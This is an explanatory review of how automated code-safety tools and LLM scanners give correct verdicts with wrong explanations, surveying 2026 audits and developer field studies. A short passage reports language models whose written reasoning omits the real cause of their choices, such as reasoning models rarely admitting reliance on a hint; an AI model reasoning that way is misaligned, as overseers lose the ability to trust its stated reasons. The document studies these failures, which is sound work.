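# Wrong explanations from automated safety tools, and how often human reviewers notice them

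## How a finding can be right and its explanation wrong

Automated safety tools look for faults in software or in the behaviour of AI systems and report them to a person, who decides what to do. Many of them are static analysers, which inspect code for defects without running it. These include linters, which catch common coding mistakes, and many security scanners. Other scanners use a large language model to check code for vulnerabilities. A monitor is an AI model that reads another AI system's actions or reasoning and flags misbehaviour.

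Every automated safety tool produces findings, each of which is a report with a verdict, a location and an explanation. The verdict is the yes-or-no judgement that something is wrong, and the explanation is the tool's stated reason for that verdict. The scanning service run by the code-hosting company GitHub is typical. Its alerts show the line of code that triggered them, the nature of the problem and a severity level, according to *Code scanning alerts* in the service's documentation.

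A tool's finding and its explanation can fail separately. A scanner may correctly flag a function as unsafe but give a reason that belongs to some other defect, or to one that does not exist. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants to know whether there is a problem, but usually not to someone who has to repair the code, because the repair depends on the reason.

### The evict_entry example

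Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, illustrate the problem with a short C function, `evict_entry`, that throws an item out of a cache. It contains a use-after-free: the program releases a block of memory and then reads it, by which time the block may hold something else. Bugs of this kind can crash a program or give an attacker a way in. The relevant lines do the following:

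- Line 9 looks up the cache entry, `e`, and line 10 stops if there isn't one.
- Line 11 calls another function, `cache_remove`. A comment beside the call describes it as removing the entry. The comment is out of date: `cache_remove` only takes a key out of an index, and frees no memory.
- Line 12 lowers `e->refs`, a count of how many users the entry still has, and tests whether it has reached zero.
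- If it has, line 13 releases the entry's name and line 14 releases the entry itself.
- Line 16 writes `e->name` to a log.

The defect is at line 16, which reads a name that line 13 may already have released. Hu and colleagues asked a language model to find the vulnerability and explain it. The model correctly reported a use-after-free, but its explanation relied on the stale comment. It said that `cache_remove` frees the entry on line 11 and that line 12 then reads freed memory when it looks up the count. Both claims are false. A second language model, assigned to judge the explanation, relied on the same comment and missed the error.

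Hu and colleagues warn that engineers who act on such reasoning may write broken patches. They give no example for this function, but one is easy to construct. A developer who believes that line 11 releases the entry will probably move the `cache_remove` call to the end of the function so that the count comes first. When the count reaches zero, lines 13 and 14 still release the name and the entry, and line 16 still reads the name. A more thorough developer with the same belief might think that line 14 releases the entry a second time, and delete that line. Then nothing releases the entry, so the program leaks memory, and line 16 still prints a string that line 13 has freed. Nothing in the explanation would lead a developer to the repair that works, which is to write the log message before releasing anything. If the scanner flags the patched function again, the developer may think the bug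 is already fixed and dismiss the new alert as a false alarm.

### The four combinations

Crossing right and wrong verdicts with right and wrong explanations gives four cases. For `evict_entry` they would look like this:

| Verdict | Explanation | What the tool might report | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Vulnerable: line 16 reads a name that line 13 has released | Correct |
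| Right | Wrong | Vulnerable: `cache_remove` frees the entry and line 12 reads it | Correct |
| Wrong | Right | Safe, after a trace that includes the release on line 13 and the read on line 16 | Error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Safe: nothing releases the name before line 16 | Error |

An ordinary accuracy score counts a correct verdict as a success even when the reason given for it is wrong. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They tested ten language models on known vulnerabilities and on the patched versions of the same code, and had another model compare each stated cause with one that human experts had checked. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 came with wrong reasoning. In their own scoring, Lu and colleagues therefore count it as a miss when a model flags vulnerable code for the wrong reason.

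Models rarely give a wrong verdict with a right explanation. Lu and colleagues read a sample of 400 outputs by hand and found 14 such cases, in which the model called patched code vulnerable while describing the patch correctly or raising some other concern about the code. Hu and colleagues mention the opposite error, in which a model traces a vulnerability step by step and then concludes that the code is safe.

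The rate of wrong explanations depends on how a study defines "wrong". Lu and colleagues count an explanation as a mismatch if it gives a different cause, points to the wrong variable, function, path or check, or leaves out an essential causal link. They also count an explanation that is generic and not grounded in the specific code. This last criterion is stricter than the others, because a generic explanation can still be true.

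### Where wrong explanations come from

A static analyser produces a result each time code matches the pattern described by one of its rules. According to GitHub's *About SARIF output*, a result that CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, writes to a file contains the rule's identifier, a message and a location. Some messages have placeholders that link to other places in the code, so part of the text can vary from match to match. The rule's help text is a templated explanation that stays the same for every match. Its author wrote it with a typical case in mind, before seeing the code in question.

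Suppose a rule flags database queries built by joining strings, and shows the same warning each time, that an attacker could insert commands. One flagged query joins only constants, so an attacker can't change it, but the joined string is missing a space and the query fails. The line needs fixing, but not for the reason given, and a developer who relies on the warning will look for a way an attacker could get in instead of the missing space.

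Some services add a second text, which a language model writes after the analyser has finished. One example is Copilot Autofix, GitHub's feature for suggesting fixes to CodeQL alerts. According to GitHub's *What is an Application Card?*, the model receives the alert data, short snippets around the places the alert mentions, roughly the first ten lines of each file involved, and the rule's help text, and it produces a code change and an explanation of the change. The list doesn't include the rule's code or the rest of the program, so the model has to infer why the rule matched and what functions outside the snippets do. Its best evidence may be an outdated comment in a snippet. GitHub warns that a suggested fix may leave the vulnerability in place or be in the wrong place in the code.

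GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* describes a newer version that narrows the gap by using an agent that explores code beyond the affected file and can re-run CodeQL to validate its fix. A clean re-run shows that the alert has gone away, but the explanation could still be wrong.

A language model can correctly flag a function as vulnerable and still misidentify the bug, even though the same model produces both the verdict and the explanation. In an example from Lu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined a function in which a call to `strncpy`, a text-copying routine, reads beyond the memory it should. The model flagged the function but named a different call, `sprintf`, as the main problem and described the faulty `strncpy` as good practice. A developer following this explanation would likely fix `sprintf` and leave the bug in place. Lu and colleagues found that models misread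 real code or drew faulty inferences from it more often than they invented things, such as variables that don't exist, which probably makes the errors harder to spot. Models also make assumptions about code they can't see; Hu and colleagues found such unverifiable claims in 19 to 34% of the responses they audited.

### True and faithful explanations

An explanation can be wrong about the code or wrong about the tool. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) keeps the same distinction. Neither property makes an explanation true. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations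 of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue this for models that scientists use to study nature, where making an explanation more faithful only gives a better description of the model.

The explanation of `evict_entry` may well be faithful. If the model relied on the stale comment, the explanation accurately describes how it made its mistake. Templated explanations are often faithful in a similar way, because the rule did match the pattern they describe.

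*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports on a model that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and in its written reasoning it attributed the choice to the show having been a big hit. That description of the show is fair, but the paper lists this as a case where the reasoning leaves out the cause of the choice. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites similar omissions in other tests, where models trained with reinforcement learning to reason acknowledged their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

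A reviewer can check whether the `evict_entry` explanation is true by opening `cache_remove` and looking for a call that frees the entry. Checking whether it is faithful requires experimenting on the model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes that a reasoning step was irrelevant to the answer if replacing the step with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. Another test for `evict_entry` would be to correct the comment and see whether the model still places the fault at line 12.

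Jacovi and Goldberg think people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation. Reviewers who have the code can still check whether the explanation is true, which is what they need to repair a single function. Faithfulness matters more to someone deciding how far to trust the tool on the next function.

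### What reviewers do with a finding

A reviewer can accept a finding, reject it, or accept the verdict but correct the explanation. Software tends to support only the first two. GitHub's *Resolving code scanning alerts* describes closing an alert either by fixing the code or by dismissing the alert with a recorded reason and an optional comment. The dismissal reason records why someone left the code alone. For example, "Mitigated", announced in GitHub's *Code scanning adds a mitigated alert dismissal reason* (2026), covers a vulnerability that stays in the code while something outside it, such as a firewall, limits the risk. A developer who agrees that the code is broken but disagrees about why has to fix it and write the corrected explanation somewhere else, perhaps in the description of the change.

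Noticing a wrong explanation can also lead a reviewer to dismiss a real bug. For example, a reviewer might open `cache_remove`, see that it frees nothing, and dismiss the correct finding as a false positive. On GitHub, the dismissal applies to every branch of the project, and the same code will not raise the alert again. The dismissal reason the reviewer chooses may also affect whether the rule stays in future analyses.

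A wrong explanation can lead to the wrong priority as well as the wrong fix. CodeQL assigns a security severity to each rule, not to each finding. GitHub's engineers set it at the 75th percentile of the severity scores for published vulnerabilities in the rule's weakness category. If a finding is in the wrong category, it gets the wrong severity, and developers may fix a trivial bug before a dangerous one.

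People also learn from explanations. A developer who accepts the wrong explanation of `evict_entry` will believe that `cache_remove` frees entries, and may stop freeing them elsewhere in the program. GitHub offers Autofix partly to help developers with little training in secure coding, who have the least knowledge to check an explanation against.

### Automation bias and the detection rate

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of checking for oneself. Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises research on both from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the aid did not flag. The developer who patches `evict_entry` makes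 both errors, moving line 11 because the explanation pointed to it and overlooking line 16 because the explanation did not.

Adding explanations does not reliably reduce over-reliance. In the research that Liu and Gao review, explanations sometimes increased it, and reduced it when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can quickly check the claim about `cache_remove` by reading one short function, but checking a claim about a path through a dozen files may take as long as finding the bug from scratch.

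Over-reliance on a tool's explanations is better measured by the detection rate, the share of wrong explanations that a reviewer identifies as wrong, than by how often reviewers agree with the tool. Suppose a tool reports 100 findings, all with correct verdicts but 30 with wrong explanations. One reviewer accepts everything unread. A more careful reviewer checks every explanation, accepts all 100 verdicts and corrects the 30 wrong explanations. Both agree with the tool's verdicts 100% of the time, but their detection rates are 0% and 100%. If the careful reviewer dismisses those 30 findings instead of correcting their explanations, agreement drops to 70% and 30 real defects go unrepaired, but the detection rate stays at 100%. A study also has to count objections to correct explanations, because a reviewer who calls every explanation wrong would have a detection rate of 100% too.

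Users' accuracy on a task is an even less direct measure of whether a tool's explanations are correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this tool because the highlights would help them tell right answers from wrong ones, but the highlights would not show how the tool reached its answers. Trust ratings have a similar weakness, because a person can report healthy suspicion of a tool and still miss the particular explanation that is false.

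Calculating a detection rate requires knowing which explanations are wrong, and a log of fixed and dismissed alerts does not record this. An organisation can get this information by seeding a reviewer's queue with findings whose explanations are known to be wrong. Liu and Gao did something similar with language models as the reviewers. They fabricated some of the analysis notes given to the models, and recorded separately whether a model disputed a note and whether its verdict on the code was correct.

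## Audits of explanations written by AI scanners and code reviewers

An audit of explanations compares the reason a model gives for its verdict with the actual defect in the code. In five such studies from 2026, the share of wrong explanations ranged from under 1% to about 60%, depending on the code, the model and the definition of "wrong". None of the studies measured whether a person reading the explanations would notice the wrong ones.

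### Real vulnerabilities

Hu and colleagues took 64 use-after-free bugs from SVEN, a public collection of real vulnerabilities that includes each function before and after its repair. They asked GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol, Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 26B to judge whether each function was vulnerable and explain why, and two human security experts read all the responses. Half the functions were vulnerable, so random guessing would score 50%, and the models' verdicts were right 46 to 60% of the time. The models named the correct type of vulnerability in only 3 to 16% of cases.

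One of the two faults the experts counted in the explanations was unverifiable claims about unseen code or project conventions. These appeared in 19% of GPT-5.5's responses, 22% of Gemma's, 28% of GPT-5.6-sol's and 34% of Sonnet 5's. In one response, Sonnet 5 labeled a Linux kernel function safe on the grounds that the kernel always calls it with a valid argument. The claim may be true, but nothing in the code the model received confirmed it.

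The other fault was a false statement about the outside world, such as one about a published vulnerability. Only Sonnet 5 cited outside facts often, in 44% of its responses, and 61% of what it cited was wrong. If each of those responses cited one fact, about 27% of Sonnet 5's responses contained a false one. Some of these judgements are arguable. In Hu and colleagues' example, the model cited a vulnerability that they class as a reference-counting defect rather than a use-after-free. Reference-counting mistakes are a common cause of use-after-free bugs, so calling the citation wrong may overstate how misleading it was.

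Hu and colleagues state in their abstract that approximately 60% of correct verdicts came with "fabricated or unverifiable claims". None of the paper's tables reports that share, and readers can't calculate it because the published audit results don't separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones. The closest number in the text is 55 to 61%, the share of cited outside facts that were false. The table gives only Sonnet 5's 61%, because the other three models cited fewer than three such facts each. The share of citations that are false is also different from the share of explanations that are flawed. The 19 to 34% range is the better figure to quote from this audit, though it covers all responses, whatever their verdict.

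Lu and colleagues studied how often a correct verdict rests on the wrong cause. They had ten models judge 114 published vulnerabilities and their patched versions twice, once with only the code and its context and once with a hint naming the type of weakness to look for. GPT-5 wrote a reference explanation for each vulnerability from patches, bug reports and developers' discussions. Two of the researchers worked out the cause of 100 vulnerabilities for themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on all of them. Human reviewers settled the other 14.

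GPT-5 then compared all 4,560 answers with the references. It judged that 34.6% of correct verdicts without the hint and 26.1% with it came with the wrong cause, or 30.3% overall. Grok-4, one of the strongest models in the group, gave the wrong cause for 30.5% of its correct verdicts without the hint. To check GPT-5's judging, two people coded 200 answers it had passed and 200 it had failed. They overruled it on 1.5% of the passes and 9% of the failures. If the same error rates hold among correct verdicts, the true overall figure is nearer 29%.

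The 30.3% also includes correct verdicts that patched code was safe, and results can be much worse for vulnerable code alone. Without the hint, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable functions but gave the right cause for fewer than 10% of them, so at least seven in eight of its correct detections came with a wrong reason.

Lu and colleagues used the hand-coded answers to identify 12 ways the reasoning fails. One of the most frequent is arguing for a bug while ignoring evidence against it, such as a check a few lines earlier that already prevents it. Another is misreading the logic inside a single function. When GPT-5 sorted the mismatched answers by type, it classified 109 of DeepSeek V3's as ignored evidence and 66 of Claude Sonnet 4's as misread logic, but only 21 of Grok-4's as outright fabrication. One failure often leads to another. For example, a model misidentifies which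 branch of the code will run, then bases a causal explanation on that mistake.

Lu and colleagues rewrote 100 small test programs without changing what they did, for example by renaming variables and adding code that never runs. Without the hint, the models' reasoning scores fell by an average of 26.7 points. These changes should have had little effect on a model that followed the program's logic, so some of the correct explanations probably relied on familiar surface features.

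CORRECT, a 2025 evaluation framework, had already tested models on real vulnerabilities with their surrounding code. Lu and colleagues object that reference explanations in such evaluations often come from general vulnerability descriptions or broad weakness categories. A judge using such a reference can tell whether a model identified the right type of bug, but would have trouble telling whether it found the line responsible.

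### Checking an explanation without an answer key

Someone using a scanner on new code has no reference explanation. Hu and colleagues built an auditing program, VERA, for this situation. It checks whether an explanation fits the code and whether it contradicts itself, and it needs no knowledge of the real defect. Free prose is hard to check in this way, so the model has to fill in a structured reasoning record with four parts:

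- The scope lists the relevant variables, their starting states, and every operation that allocates, releases or reads memory.
- The trace goes through each path in order and states how each operation changes the memory, for instance from allocated to freed.
- The property audit states, for each type of weakness, whether the trace shows it.
- The conclusion gives the verdict.

For example, the model's record for `evict_entry`, the cache function with the stale comment, lists a release by `cache_remove` and a read of the count on line 12, but omits the releases on lines 13 and 14 and the read on line 16. These omissions are easy to overlook in prose, but a simple program can compare the list with the code and report what is missing.

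VERA runs eight checks. Five are fixed rules that test whether the listed variables and operations match the code, whether each step belongs to a declared path, whether the model relies on code that can never run, whether the trace skips an operation, and whether each change of state follows from a real operation in the right order. Two use a language model, one to look for unsupported assumptions and the other for mistakes about different names for the same memory. The last uses both methods to check whether the verdict agrees with the trace.

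To test the checks, Hu and colleagues planted errors in records that had come out clean or nearly so. VERA caught every planted error in the order of state changes, in the path references and in the agreement between trace and verdict. It caught only 53 to 68% of the errors in scope, and 20 to 47% of the unsupported assumptions when GPT-4.1 was the judge. Trusting a stale comment is an unsupported assumption, but in the `evict_entry` case it also breaks the rule on state changes, because nothing in the code shows `cache_remove` freeing anything.

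Hu and colleagues then ran VERA on records from six models, covering five types of memory and resource bugs. Errors were about as common in records with correct verdicts as in those with incorrect ones. In both groups, 39% of records had a faulty state change. Counting defects in the record is a stricter standard than a developer would apply, because a record can fail for omitting an operation that has no bearing on the bug, even when its explanation points to the right line.

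Hu and colleagues write that VERA exposes 87% of reasoning errors that AI judges miss. They compared VERA with a language model that looked for flaws in free-form explanations. Where VERA's rules had found an error, this judge found none 86.8% of the time. The 87% is therefore a rate of disagreement between two automated methods, and no human labels show which was right. As Hu and colleagues describe the set-up, the judge also read a different text from the one VERA checked, so some of the errors may not have been in the text it read.

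Another comparison in the same paper points to a lower rate. VERA and the judge both found an error in 20 to 38% of records and disagreed on 55 to 72%, depending on the judge model. Even if every disagreement was an error that only VERA found, the judge would have missed 59 to 78% of the records that VERA flagged. The 86.8% may be based on individual errors instead of records.

Some of the misses were certainly real. One record described a pointer being set to null and used in the next step, yet its conclusion was that the code had no null-pointer errors. The judge passed it and praised the analysis. But when Hu and colleagues told the judge to work through the eight categories one by one, it became much stricter and reported missing steps in 76 to 97% of explanations, compared with VERA's 26%. An error rate from an AI judge with no answer key therefore depends heavily on the judge's instructions.

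Lu and colleagues also propose a structured format in which each reasoning step must include references to the earlier steps it relies on. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use this format. It scored 78.9% on their combined measure of verdict and reasoning, compared with 76.1% for the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the hint.

### Hardware code, where most explanations were right

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found far fewer wrong explanations. The benchmark has 114 pairs of short modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. One module in each pair is correct and the other fails its tests, usually because a language model wrote it badly. Twelve models each received a specification and one module at a time, and returned a verdict with a short reason.

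The models correctly flagged a buggy module 1,309 times. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the explanations for these flags without knowing which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke ties. In 94% of cases the explanation named the real defect. Another 50 explanations described a defect that did not exist, and 23 were too vague to assess. A person checked the 50 and agreed with the judges on 48. Each judge rated explanations from its own model family more favourably, by up to 9 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6's case.

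Llama 3.3 70B accounts for much of the remaining 6%. It gave the right reason for only 47 of its 84 correct detections, while the other eleven models together gave the right reason for 97% of theirs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 named the real defect every time they flagged a buggy module.

One of the wrong explanations concerns a module whose specification required all stored values to change only on the rising edge of the clock. The bug was an asynchronous reset, which takes effect without waiting for the clock. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged the module, but for the way it declared and assigned an output called `z`, which is legal in SystemVerilog, the current version of the language. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly accepted that construct but missed the reset and passed the module. This was the only bug Gemini missed in the test. An ordinary accuracy score counts GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4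 as correct and Gemini as wrong, even though none of the three identified the reset as the bug.

A model can detect most bugs by flagging nearly everything. GPT-4.1 flagged 98% of the buggy modules, but also 59% of the correct ones. Still, when a module had a bug, GPT-4.1 identified the right one 92% of the time, so most of its correct detections were not luck.

### Whether asking for an explanation changes the verdict

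Asking a model to explain its verdict may change the verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short Python programs with a written requirement and asked whether each program met it. One prompt asked only for yes or no. A second also asked for an explanation. A third asked for an explanation and a repaired program whenever the answer was "no".

Longer prompts made most models reject more correct programs. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 58.5% when it also had to explain, and 73.2% when it had to explain and repair. The share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate for correct programs rose less, from 26.2% to 36.0%, and Mistral Small's fell slightly when it had to explain its verdict but not repair the program.

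In about half of the false rejections with a stated reason, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show the error. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. It rarely complained about style or speed. These explanations would therefore look like ordinary bug reports to a developer.

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and began by checking the test programs. The check turned up serious problems. The tests for one of the three benchmarks defined their assertions but never ran them, so any program that loaded would pass. The same benchmark's 533 pairs of programs came from only 91 distinct tasks, which meant that one wrong label could count many times over. Farrag removed programs whose labels failed stronger tests, added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks,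 and later reviewed disputed programs against their written requirements. The share of correct programs that models rejected fell at each stage:

| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, labels after case-by-case review | 3.7% | 5.9% |

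Asking for an explanation and a fix still increased false rejections, but by much less than in the earlier study. The increase was 5.4 percentage points on the audited labels (95% interval 4.0 to 6.7) and 2.2 points after the case-by-case review. The relative increases were closer, with false rejections rising by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5 in both studies. Better models and better labels lowered the baseline rate of false rejections, and the absolute increase fell with it.

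Many of the apparent false rejections were correct. Farrag rechecked the programs that were labeled correct but that at least one model had rejected, and found another 39 that were defective. In 29 of those, a model had already identified the defect. Any audit that relies on benchmark labels may count correct explanations like these as errors, which makes models look worse than they are.

Asking for an explanation changes the verdict, which is odd because the prompt in both studies asks for the verdict first. A model that doesn't reason privately beforehand has already given its verdict when it starts to explain. The wording of the prompt may be responsible, since a request for a justification and a repair after every "no" may suggest that there is something to find. Jin and Chen favour a similar interpretation.

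Mahmud tested how the order of the reason and the verdict affected three models. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average when nothing else changed. Telling the models to trace the code step by step, but still give the verdict first, lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Making both changes raised it by 13 points. With both changes, the share of correct modules that GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected fell from 59% to 19%, but the share of bugs it missed rose from 2% to 9%.

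When models gave the verdict first, their explanations sometimes contradicted it. Gemma 4 called one module correct, worked through its logic, and concluded in the same answer that it was buggy. Jin and Chen also found contradictions. When the models contradicted themselves, GPT-4o usually rejected a program and then described it as sound, while Gemini 2.0 Flash usually accepted a program and then listed its faults. A reader could catch these contradictions without looking at the code.

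### Why the rates differ

The headline rates count different things:

| Study | What counts as wrong | Out of | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Makes a claim that nobody can check from the code provided | All responses | 19–34% |
| Lu and colleagues | Gives a different cause from the reference, or only a generic one | Correct verdicts | 30.3% |
| Jin and Chen | Does not match the labelled type of bug | Correct rejections | 25–62% |
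| Mahmud | Does not name the real defect | Correct detections | 6% |
| Farrag | Does not identify the planted defect | Correct rejections | 0.5% |

The last row comes from an exploratory check that Farrag added after the main design. Model judges were given the buggy program, the correct program and the difference between them, and judged whether each explanation had located the bug. Before the main judging, they correctly classified 120 control explanations, including 30 that had been rewritten to identify a correct line as the bug.

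Farrag's study and Jin and Chen's used largely the same Python programs. Their results differ partly because of newer models, but more because of how they defined a correct explanation. Jin and Chen sorted bugs into six broad types, such as "missing logic" and "value misuse", and had GPT-4o check whether each explanation matched the bug's labelled type. Between 38 and 75% of explanations did, depending on the model and benchmark, while 91 to 100% described the symptom correctly.

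One of their mismatches concerns a function that counts the digits of a number. Its loop stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model's explanation identified the loop condition as the fault and gave the correct stopping value. GPT-4o marked the type as wrong because the explanation classified the bug as "missing logic" and the label was "value misuse". A developer could fix the function from that explanation. Farrag's judges would very likely have passed it, since they checked for the bug's location.

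Mahmud's definition is lenient as well. The judges accepted explanations that only partly identified the defect, and they allowed imprecise wording. Lu and colleagues fail an explanation that leaves out an essential causal link, so the same explanation could pass Mahmud's audit and fail theirs.

The amount of code a model can see also matters. Mahmud's modules are 6 to 134 lines long and come with a full specification, and Farrag's programs are short, self-contained functions with a written requirement. Hu and colleagues gave the models fragments of large projects. The effect is clearest for resources that a program opens and never releases, because the release may happen in code outside the fragment. For these bugs, the models flagged 75% of the real cases but also 73% of the safe functions. Some of the models' records contained release operations that appear nowhere in the code, so models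 seem inclined to invent code they can't see.

Some bugs are easier to diagnose than others, even when all the code is available. In Jin and Chen's results, explanations matched the label for 81% of bugs where the code lacked something, but for fewer than half of bugs where it did something unnecessary. Lu and colleagues found that models gave the wrong cause in 72.5% of all their answers on null-pointer errors without the hint, and in 52% with it. The hint made no difference for integer overflows.

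Stronger models generally explain the same material better. In Mahmud's test, Llama 3.3 70B correctly explained 41% of all the buggy modules and Gemini 3.1 Pro explained 99%. Many of the models that Lu and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and some are small, so their 30.3% probably overstates the rate for current models. However, the recent models in the human audit by Hu and colleagues still rarely identified the type of bug in fragments of real projects. No study here tried the same models on both short self-contained programs and fragments of large ones, so the separate effects of model strength and type of code are unknown.

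A correct explanation doesn't guarantee a correct repair either. The models in Farrag's study located the bug almost every time, and 93.1% of their proposed fixes passed the tests. The pass rate was 85.1% on the two strictest test suites. The models also rejected some correct programs, and 28.9% of their unnecessary edits to these programs failed the tests or would not run. That figure excludes programs that later proved defective.

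### What a reader would see

The judges in these audits had information that a working reviewer lacks. Mahmud's judges saw the correct module and the failing test's output, and Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the true cause. To recognise a wrong explanation, the judges mostly had to compare it with what they had been given. A developer with a new finding has to work out what is wrong with the code before checking the explanation, and an audit can't measure how often developers try to do this or how often they succeed.

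Three of the five rates in the table also leave out false alarms, covering only correct detections or rejections. A tool's users see its false alarms too, and the reason given for flagging correct code is nearly always wrong. In Mahmud's test, the models made 1,309 correct detections but also flagged correct modules 325 times. Including those false alarms lowers the share of findings with a correct explanation from 94% to 76%.

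That figure assumes that half of all modules are buggy. If only one in ten were buggy and both tools performed as they did in the test, about one in seven of GPT-4.1's findings would identify a real defect, compared with about 86% of Claude Haiku 5.5's. GPT-4.1's users would soon learn to doubt it and might dismiss the few findings that mattered. Claude Haiku 5.5's users would see wrong explanations so rarely that they might stop checking.

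## Field studies of developers using scanners, linters and review bots

Developers who disagree with a finding often leave a record, such as a code comment that silences the warning or a reply to the bot that raised it. Researchers have used these records, along with interviews and surveys, to measure what developers did with findings or remembered doing. None of these studies started from a set of explanations known to be wrong, so they cannot establish how often developers notice wrong ones.

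### How a rule produces its message

When code matches a rule, a static analyser fills names and line numbers into the rule's fixed text. Flawfinder, for example, scans C and C++ programs for calls to dangerous functions. For each call, it reports the location, the function's name, a severity score, the type of weakness, a short description and a proposed fix (Smith, Nguyen Quang Do and Murphy-Hill, 2020, *Why Can't Johnny Fix Vulnerabilities*). The fix is often just the name of a safer function. Most of the report depends only on which function the program calls, so a harmless call may get the same explanation as a harmful one.

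Latappy, Degueule and colleagues point out in *What the Fix?* (2024) that writing one text to suit every match is difficult. In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (2025), Hu, Wang and colleagues describe a JavaScript warning that shows what can go wrong.

In JavaScript, a constructor is a function that creates an object. Programmers call it with the keyword `new` and, by convention, capitalise its name. Suppose a developer writes `Invoice(data)` instead of `new Invoice(data)`. A linter that flags calls to capitalised functions without `new` will correctly flag this one. But the same pattern also matches a different mistake, capitalising the name of an ordinary function. The warning's fixed text covers only that other mistake, and its advice is to rename the function.

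Renaming `Invoice` to `invoice` will probably remove the warning, because the pattern depends on the capital letter, but the call will still lack `new`. A developer who knows that `Invoice` is a constructor can see that the advice is wrong, but may conclude that the verdict is wrong too.

A message can also be false because the analyser parsed the code incorrectly. Hu, Wang and colleagues give the example of a JavaScript function that fetches events from a database inside a `try`/`catch` block, which handles errors. The static analyser PMD flagged the block with the message "Unnecessary block". The parser that PMD uses can't handle `async` and `await`, and it drops some of the statements near them. This limitation caused 51 false positives in the study. PMD also missed what appears to be a real bug in the function. The error branch calls `send` twice, whereas the success branch sets a status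 and calls `send` once. A developer who followed PMD's advice would remove the error handling instead of fixing it.

Developers who don't understand a warning can look up the rule's documentation. Latappy and colleagues checked the documentation of 119 rules from 16 analysers for what triggers the rule, why it matters and how to fix the code. The documentation described the trigger for 93% of the rules, but explained why the rule matters for only 50%. Of the ten rules they examined from Pylint, a popular Python linter, only one had such an explanation. They also had 85 developers judge the documentation of 12 rules, and found that explanations of why a rule matters were more likely to have quality problems than the other two parts.

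Only 6% of the rules had a section on when not to use them. Without one, a developer has little help deciding whether a general explanation applies to the code at hand. Latappy and colleagues studied whether the documentation was complete and useful. They did not test it against actual matches, so their study doesn't show how often it was false.

### Warnings that developers dismiss

Developers have long complained about unclear warnings. In 2013, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 20 developers about the static analysers they used at work. Smith and colleagues list problems that this and similar studies found, including poor explanations, long waits and tools that fit badly into developers' work.

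Hu, Wang and colleagues found that poor messages can lead developers to discard correct findings. Most analysers let developers suppress a warning, usually by adding a special comment to the code. The researchers collected 459 reasons for suppressing a warning or deciding not to fix it, from open-source Python projects and from students' projects in Java and JavaScript. In 31 cases (6.8%), the tool had found a real problem, but an inaccurate message led the developer to believe that there was nothing to fix. Another 158 cases (34.4%) were false positives. Developers therefore dismissed a warning as mistaken in 189 cases, and in about one in six of these the tool had found a real problem.

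Some of these developers probably did notice that the message didn't fit their code, and wrongly took the mismatch as evidence against the verdict. A reviewer of the `evict_entry` finding might do the same.

The 6.8% covers only warnings that developers chose not to fix, so it is not the share of all messages that mislead. For example, someone who renamed a constructor as advised would not be counted. Also, 19 of the 31 cases came from the students, who were in their third or fourth year of university, and professional developers may be better at recognizing misleading messages.

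A suppression can keep hiding warnings long after a developer adds it. In one Python project, a comment near the top of a file hid three warnings at first. It later hid 56 more about a different part of the program. Most developers working hundreds of lines further down would not have known it was there.

Nguyen Quang Do and colleagues studied 87 developers at the German software company Software AG and found that 44% of participants marked warnings as false positives based on their type alone. Some also ignored or suppressed warnings whose descriptions they did not understand. The developers were short of time and mostly used the analysers between other tasks.

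Dismissing matches by type is a reasonable response to templated explanations, since the text is the same each time. But if the explanation is false for the first few matches, the developer may dismiss later ones without looking at them, including one for which it is true.

Some analysers produce more specific explanations. The Clang Static Analyzer, which checks C and C++ programs, explains a bug with a series of notes along the path that leads to it. In *Confirming the Impact of Warning Message Quality in the Clang Static Analyzer* (April 2026), Umann and Porkoláb surveyed developers on which notes they find useful. They wrote five programs based on real bugs and prepared two or three versions of the report for each. Developers at Ericsson and at C++ meetups in Hungary rated every note in a report on a scale of 1 to 4, without knowing that other versions existed. The survey received 64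 responses.

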